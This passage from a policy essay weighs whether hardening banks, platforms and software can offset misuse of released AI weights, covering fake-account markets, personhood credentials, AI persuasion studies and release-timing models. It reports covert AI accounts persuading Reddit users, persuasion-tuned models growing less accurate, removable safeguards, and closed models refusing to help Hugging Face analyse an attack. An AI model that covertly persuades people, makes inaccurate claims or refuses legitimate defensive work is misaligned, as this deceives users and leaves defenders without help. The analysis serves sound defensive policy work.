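Removal raised the effective price of an X account more than fivefold, but only to 7 cents. Across the seven platforms, the average removal rate was 50%, compared with 13% in 2024 and 20% in 2021. VKontakte and X account for much of this, and the average for the other five is 35%.

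Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place. Much of the removal may also come too late, because most posts get little attention after three days, and about 76.5% of the purchased engagement arrived within that time. That share was down from about 96% in 2024, which the researchers take as a sign that platforms have become better at slowing delivery.

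User reports achieved little. When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts still active, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed the fake activity on posts the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on the other posts.

In 2019, NATO StratCom COE estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. In 2025, the accounts in the test still mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and products, although on several platforms they also amplified posts praising China's armed forces. Higher prices for fake accounts would therefore hinder scammers as well as influence operations.

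Sellers of fake engagement are harder to disrupt through their payments than the spam pharmacies of 2011 were, because those pharmacies depended on a few banks. The sellers mainly take cryptocurrency, and Latvia's financial intelligence unit could reliably trace only four of the researchers' ten payments.

Purchased likes can make a post look popular, but they don't guarantee that any real person reads it. Advertising reaches people more directly, and it weakens the argument that distribution is expensive. For €130, the researchers ran advertisements from purchased accounts and received 206,234 views, or nearly 1,600 per euro. The advertisements got only 200 likes, about one per thousand views, so few viewers seem to have been interested. Even so, if a platform doesn't verify its advertisers, an operation can buy an audience that its fake accounts would struggle to build.

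### Proof that an account belongs to one person

A phone number is poor evidence that an account belongs to a separate person, because one person can rent thousands of numbers. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that would prove its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to use it to link a person's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

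Suppose a woman gets a credential from a government office that has checked her passport. In one possible design, her phone stores a secret key that the office has certified, and she uses it to join a forum as follows:

1. The forum asks for proof that she holds a valid credential.
2. Her phone combines the secret key with the forum's name to compute a pseudonym, which is always the same for that forum.
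3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it comes from a valid credential but reveals nothing else about her.
4. The forum checks the proof and looks for an existing account with the same pseudonym.

If she tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same pseudonym again. Her phone computes an unrelated pseudonym for a dating site, so the two sites can't tell from the credential that they share a user. If the forum bans her, she can't return with the same credential.

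Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution decides who can take part online. People could then hold more than one credential, but only a limited number. With five issuers and one account per credential, an operation would need at least 200 people's credentials to open 1,000 accounts.

An operator might rent credentials from their owners. A platform can't easily tell who uses an account after the owner has verified it, and Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if there is no limit on how many accounts a credential can verify. With a limit, people who rent out a credential give up their own place on that platform. Requiring regular renewal also forces the operator to go back to the owner. If owners charged $5 per account, 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000. This is about the same as with Japanese phone numbers, but 50 times as much as with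 British ones. That price would deter many scammers, though a government could easily pay it.

The privacy guarantee covers only the credential. A website can still recognise people by their browser, and a dishonest one could ask for a photo of a passport, claiming it was needed to renew the credential. Users also have to trust the issuer not to create extra credentials for its own purposes.

Exclusion may be harder to prevent. About 850 million people have no official identification, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Even where credentials are voluntary, readers may distrust anyone who posts without one. Mistaken bans would also do more harm than now, because the banned person couldn't open another account.

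### Human checks already in use

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is a large working example. Its camera, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they haven't enrolled before. Tinder lets users use it to show that a real person is behind a profile. About 17.9 million people had enrolled by April, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the world's population, far too few for a large social network to make enrolment compulsory.

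Zoom began offering the system to all its business customers in October. The software compares the Orb's photograph with a new selfie and the video from the call, then displays a "Human" badge (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but employers can extend it to 30 days, so it may show only that the account holder passed a check some time ago.

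Regulators have objected to how World recruits people. Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete data collected there, and the Philippine privacy commission told it to stop collecting data. Both found that offering people cryptocurrency had undermined their consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner considered collecting face and iris images excessive in itself.

Reddit announced a less intrusive approach in March 2026. It plans to use passkeys and outside tools to check that a human is present without learning who they are, according to Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*. It also labels permitted automated accounts "App", according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. A passkey can show that someone unlocked a device, but it can't rule out that the same person runs 50 other accounts. The check should therefore work better against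 fully automated accounts than against an operator willing to unlock a phone repeatedly.

### Exposing the operator

Exposure can damage an operation even when new accounts are cheap. Readers of a public takedown report learn who was addressing them, and other platforms get names, images and web addresses to search for. The operator then has to rebuild its audience as well as replace its accounts.

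Few platforms publish enough for outsiders to judge their work. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that TikTok gave the most detail, including separate reports on covert influence operations. X had published nothing on enforcement since its figures for 2024. Meta gave the number of fake accounts removed from Facebook but not from Instagram.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualified researchers study public posts, and since October 2025 researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data. The research has to concern risks within the EU, such as election manipulation. Internal data could in principle let outsiders test some of the private signals that platforms use to find fake accounts. However, if a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, the platform can ask for it to be changed. Researchers also still depend on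 platforms to cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

In late 2025, X introduced labels showing an account's country, which give every reader some of this information. The labels can expose someone who claims to be Texan but posts from another continent, but they can also mislead readers about someone who is travelling or using a VPN. Many of the vendors in the Cambridge study sell ways to evade the labels, including routing traffic through a mobile network in the chosen country.

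Labels showing an account's country could nevertheless make SIM-card rules more useful. Without them, an operation aimed at Japanese voters can use British numbers, which cost 10 cents each. If readers can see that the accounts are British, the operation has to buy Japanese numbers at about $5 each or pay to disguise the accounts' location.

### Who still looks for operations

Several American organisations that used to expose influence operations have closed or shrunk. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the three organisations behind Goldstein and colleagues' report, lost most of its staff in 2024. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed that December, and its smaller successor closed in April 2025. In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA suspended its work on election misinformation.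 In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on foreign influence operations.

Supporters of these cuts argued that the organisations had encouraged platforms to suppress lawful speech. Some of the organisations had studied ordinary citizens' posts as well as foreign governments' fake accounts.

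Platforms have withdrawn resources too. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread, and in 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the US. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes "a year of funding shocks" for fact-checkers.

Much of the remaining public work comes from European institutions, universities, security firms and the companies themselves. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic report on operations that use their closed models. The cuts make trends harder to interpret, because a fall in the number of exposed operations could mean that there are fewer operations or that fewer people are looking for them.

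### Output, reach and changed opinions

How much an influence operation publishes, how many people it reaches and how many it persuades are separate questions. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a website with ties to Russia that started using AI. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the experiment showed the articles to people who might never have found them otherwise, so it doesn't tell us whether the site reached more readers.

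The best-known evidence on reach concerns Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined repeated surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans with data on the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. People saw far more posts from politicians and American news media than from the Russian accounts. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. An earlier study described by The Moscow Times (2019) also found "no substantial effects" on users who had interacted directly with the accounts.

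These results are good evidence against large effects on typical users, but they don't rule out small ones. Even a simple percentage from a survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, while the winning margins in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 were each less than one point. The study by Eady and colleagues also covered only Twitter. It didn't cover Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which reached people through ordinary news coverage.

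Conversations with AI can have a clearer effect on opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a model that argued for a candidate. In the US, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were around 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland.

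Attackers don't need the best closed model to persuade people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Additional training for persuasion made a small open-weight Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

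The participants in both experiments had agreed to talk to a model, but an influence operation can't assume its targets will. Suppose an operation messages 100,000 people, 2% of them have a real conversation with the model, and 5% of those change their minds, for a total of 100 people. A model twice as persuasive would raise the total to 200, but a platform that blocked 90% of the messages would cut it from 100 to 10.

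The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit came closer to real conditions because its accounts joined existing discussions. According to the researchers' draft, their comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human comments did. But the forum's users had asked for opposing arguments, so the accounts had an unusually receptive audience.

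## When hardening can make up for weights that cannot be changed

A defence offsets a released model if it keeps total harm no higher than it would have been without the release. Harm depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the average loss per success. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. If the average loss stayed the same, defences had to cut the success rate by about 38% to keep total losses level. If a model made attempts ten times as common, the success rate would have to fall by 90%.

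If a spam filter misses 1% of scam emails and gangs send ten times as many, ten times as many reach their targets unless the filter's miss rate falls to 0.1%. Few filters improve that fast, so the most useful defences limit how many attacks can succeed, whatever the number of attempts. Closing mule accounts limits scammers this way, however many messages their models write.

### Five conditions

Whether a defence can offset a released model depends on five conditions:

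1. Attackers have to pass a point that the defender controls, such as a login page or a bank account.
2. One repair protects many people or machines.
3. Defenders can update the defence faster than attackers can adapt to it.
4. Defenders can see failed attempts and learn from them.
5. Whoever can act bears enough of the loss to do so.

The most important condition is that defenders control a step attackers must take, because a defence that attackers can avoid altogether offsets nothing. How well the defence holds up against attackers who adapt depends on whether repairs are shared, updates are fast and failures are visible. Incentives determine whether anyone builds and maintains it.

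| Condition | Software flaws | Scam payments | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers must pass a controlled point | Partly: they have to reach the flawed program, but phishing offers another way in | Mostly: the money has to reach an account, though cryptocurrency avoids many checks | Partly: they need accounts, but can also buy advertising or recruit real supporters |
| One repair protects many | Yes, once installed: a fix to a shared library covers every program that uses it | Partly: each bank runs its own checks, and some are much weaker than others | Partly: a removal covers one platform, but others can search for the same names |
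| Defenders update faster than attackers adapt | Rarely: an exploit can take hours, while the median organisation takes 43 days to patch | Partly: a bank can change its checks centrally, but scammers can change their story the same day | Partly: rewording posts defeats some detectors, but device records are harder to disguise |
| Failed attempts are visible | Partly: logs show attacks on a monitored network, but not a search of public code | Mostly: banks see the payments they block, though investment scams can take months to surface | Only to platforms, most of which publish little |
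| Whoever can act bears the loss | Rarely: volunteers write many of the fixes, and customers suffer when a firm loses their data | Yes for British banks, which share the cost of refunds; no for British telecoms firms and platforms | Rarely: the public bears the harm, and platforms earn money from advertising |

Scam payments meet the conditions best, especially in Britain, and influence operations meet them least well. Software benefits most from scale, because one repair can protect billions of devices, but much of that benefit is lost while owners wait to install it. A single defence can do much better than is typical for its field. For example, a passkey won't work on even a perfect copy of a login page, however well the phishing email is written.

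### The case for relying on hardening

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. This applies to closed models too. A phishing campaign involves reading public profiles, choosing people to contact and writing persuasive emails, all of which are also ordinary marketing tasks. Only the attacker's own program combines them into an attack. A developer therefore has to either make the model refuse a lot of legitimate work or accept that some attackers will get what they want.

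In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Eric Rescorla (2026) similarly argues that policy should focus on the damage that misuse causes, with different measures for each kind. He writes that safeguards work modestly well on models that a developer hosts, but sophisticated attackers can use open-weight models that are already good enough for many purposes. Restricting new releases wouldn't take those models away. For software, he would start with systems such as hospitals and water supplies, and with widely used open-source programs that no large company looks after.

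Hardening also protects against misuse that limits on open release don't cover. A bank's payment check can stop a scammer whether he used a downloaded model, a closed model whose safeguards he bypassed, or weights stolen from a developer. It can also stop a scammer using next year's model, as long as the check doesn't depend on recognising AI-written text. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a policy of keeping powerful models scarce can fail suddenly if weights leak or an adversary learns to train its own.

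Supporters disagree about how well defenders are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that better tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because they can find the same flaws and use them before patches reach users. The evidence on patching supports Rescorla. Defenders as a group do have the advantages Saxe lists, but computing power held elsewhere doesn't help a water utility that has nobody to install its updates.

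In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They compare this with the early internet, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Societies responded by improving browsers, operating systems and patching rather than restricting access to computers. The comparison shows that defenders can recover from a bad start, but the recovery took years, and attackers then didn't get a stronger tool every few months.

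### The case against

AISI objects that publishing a highly capable hacking model creates a permanent risk of misuse. Overestimating society's defences is therefore worse than underestimating them. A developer that holds back a model can publish the weights a few months later if the defences turn out to be good, but one that publishes first can't take the weights back if the defences turn out to be poor.

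Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as the evidence shows that people can manage its risks. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety, since models keep getting more capable. In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they suggest that some weights might one day go only to verified users for approved purposes. They write that each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards, society's defences and release standards all improve.

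Critics also object that developers who publish weights leave others to pay for the consequences. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows how this can happen in an economic model of release. A developer may publish a model to gain users or undercut a competitor, while the costs of misuse fall on people it will never compensate. Publication can then be profitable for the developer even if society as a whole loses. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but others may have to pay for it, such as a hospital that has to replace its old computers.

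Supporters of open release reply that holding back one model achieves little if another developer publishes an equivalent. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Tiered release therefore needs common standards, but the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers, whom Western governments can't stop from publishing.

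Withholding models has drawbacks. Developers of closed models earn money from subscriptions, so they may restrict access even when this does not improve security, as Commey notes. Restriction also concentrates power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

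Those who favour restriction can answer that delay affects some attackers more than others. If well-resourced attackers would need six months on average to steal, copy or build an equivalent AI, Commey's model gives an 86% chance that they would have one within a year anyway, so releasing the weights now adds little to what they can do by then. Release gives nearly the full benefit of the AI to opportunistic attackers, who would never have obtained one on their own, but also to defenders who can't get early access to a closed model. The net effect depends on which of these two groups is larger and what each does with the AI.

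Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop some casual attackers, which is a reason to include them in an open release. But safeguards can also obstruct defenders, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems. Hugging Face afterwards recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models but having a vetted model on one's own machines as a fallback.

### Displacement to weaker targets

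Hardening one target reduces total harm only by the amount that attackers don't make up elsewhere. Suppose a bank's new check prevents £100,000 of fraud. If half of the scammers give up and the rest steal 80% as much as before from another bank, that bank loses £40,000 and total fraud falls by £60,000.

Attackers usually lose something by moving to a new target, because they have to give up the one they preferred and learn about another. The rise in British scam losses on international payments, for example, was only about half as large as the fall in domestic fraud. Displacement can be more complete when moving is very easy. Mr. Deepfakes, a site for fake sexual images of real people, shut down in 2025 after media coverage and a new US law. Rescorla cites research indicating that total activity did not fall, because users went to other sites.

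Displaced attackers are likely to turn to organisations that can't afford better protection. At least a fifth of the cyber incidents in Verizon's latest data involved companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). In about a quarter of those, the attacker exploited a software flaw. These figures show that small companies aren't too obscure to attack, but not whether attackers had moved there from larger ones.

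The best way to limit displacement is to harden something that all the likely targets share. If every bank has to refund victims, scammers gain less by looking for a careless one. If a manufacturer ships every device with a unique password, attackers can't skip the well-run networks and use a default password on the rest. Extending Britain's refund rule to international payments would close one of the gaps that fraud may already have moved into.

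### Keeping up with stronger models

Each stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so searching and patching have no obvious end. "We're going to be doing this forever," security professionals told Tucker (2026) in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls the period between the first signs of a dangerous skill and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She says in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that limited delays and better forecasts can both lengthen it. But even a longer buffer may be too short. If open-weight models catch up after six months and a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its oldest systems, attackers will have a model with that skill for the last 12 months of the work. Defenders would have no buffer at all if, as Toner also fears, new techniques suddenly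 made already downloaded models much better at hacking.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI developed for defence may also speed up attacks. For example, attackers can also use a tool built to help defenders find flaws.

Defenders have fewer defences to renew if they choose measures that don't depend on how capable the attacker's model is. Calling back on a known number works against any cloned voice, whereas a deepfake detector may fail on the next generator's output. Memory-safe languages have the same advantage, and Rescorla thinks AI could make it affordable to rewrite old software in them. He cites Bun, a program for running JavaScript, whose developers used one of Anthropic's models to move it to Rust in less than two weeks. But Bun was written in Zig, a newer language, and there are fewer examples of moving old C or C++ code. People also can't easily review so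 much new code, so it is unclear how much security such rewrites will add.

### Harms with little to harden

Victims of sexual deepfakes usually have nothing of their own to harden. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Platforms block known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image has no match in the database. Rescorla considers it most practical for mainstream platforms and AI services to enforce rules against such material. Enforcement could greatly reduce the amount people make and share, but it can't stop someone from generating images with a model at home, and platforms can only remove an image after it has been made.

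Biological weapons differ because an attacker must also carry out physical steps. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Rescorla, would therefore defend at those steps, by controlling dangerous materials and screening orders. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage, and one successful attack could cause irreversible harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for restricting open models only after a first serious incident, since early attacks would probably be small and governments would then act quickly. Its author concedes that attempts may be too rare, and progress too fast, for such a warning. A ban after an attack would also leave the weights already released in circulation. Keeping dangerous skills out of a model before release is therefore much more important here than for scams, where defenders can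 learn from thousands of failures a day.

### Whether release should wait for defences

People on both sides accept that defenders benefit from time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing before release could give them some of that time, and Özcan and colleagues want stronger social defences as well as tiers. A compromise would be to publish weights when the relevant defences are ready. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models, describes such a policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Before a release, it assesses whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready, and it stages releases and supports defenders to help the ecosystem prepare.

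Commey calculates how likely a head start is to help. Selected defenders get the model first, and they benefit only if they put their protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent and before the public release. The probability is:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*) × *τ*))

*μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* is the rate at which attackers obtain an equivalent, *τ* is the length of the head start in years, and exp is the exponential function. Each rate is one divided by the average time in years, so the table's assumed average of six months for attackers gives *λ* = 2 a year.

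| Average time defenders need | Six-month head start | One-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 67% |
| 12 months | 26% | 32% |

Helping defenders finish in a quarter of the time more than doubles their chance of success, whereas doubling the head start raises it by only a few percentage points. Checking what defenders have done is therefore a better basis for deciding when to release weights than a date fixed in advance. Actual delays have varied widely. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and released the largest version 264 days later. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening the hosted model to users, about a quarter of the time the median organisation needs to patch a flaw known to be exploited.

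Commey suggests milestones such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of important open-source software, and help for organisations that couldn't install the protection alone. A readiness test could measure these. For software, testers could run the model on a sample of critical programs and count how many of the serious flaws it finds are patched on most machines. For fraud, they could send simulated scam payments and record how many the banks stop and how many honest payments they delay. For influence operations, they could buy fake accounts, as NATO StratCom COE does, and measure what each surviving account costs.

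The decision depends on several inputs that nobody has measured, namely how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many people would attack only if the weights were public. For now, Commey's model of the decision is more useful for deciding what to measure than for deciding what to release. Commey compared four policies, from permanent restriction to release with few safeguards, under 2,048 combinations of assumed values, and each policy came out best in some of them. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges for the assumptions and in 32% with wide ones.

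A readiness test would also need a standard that can be met. Some devices will never get a patch, so waiting until every system is safe would amount to a permanent ban on release. A better standard would be that the owners of critical systems have either fixed the flaw or blocked access to it. The test would also need an outside assessor, because a developer that wants to publish has an interest in finding that society is ready. If a competitor publishes an equivalent model during the wait, the assessor would have to reconsider, because further delay would achieve much less.

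### Who should pay

Governments have neglected this kind of work partly because it is hard to organise. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restriction also puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fair. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on access to advanced models may draw money and political attention away from improving the systems attackers target.

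Businesses that profit from a service and can make it safer should bear more of the losses when they don't. Britain's refund rule is the best example so far, since the firms that stood to lose the most cut fraud the most. Making platforms cover part of the cost when they leave reported scam adverts online, as the EU plans to do, would give them a similar incentive.

Liability doesn't suit small utilities with no spare money or volunteers who maintain free software. CSIS wants the US Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends paying for searches of open-source code and sustaining federal programmes that help fix flaws. Repairs should come before searches, because maintainers already have thousands of reports waiting. The US government has started to organise the work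 through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse announced in July 2026 that checks AI-assisted findings and sends them to the people who need to act. The announcement gave no figures on whether this gets flaws fixed faster.

AI developers have good reason to contribute more than their $12.5 million in grants to maintainers, since their products help create the maintainers' work. A charge on open-weight releases alone would be hard to justify, because criminals use closed models too. It would also be hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its weights away. A charge based on a developer's revenue in the country would avoid some of these problems, but it would raise least from companies that publish weights and sell little. Taxpayers would still pay for much of the protection.
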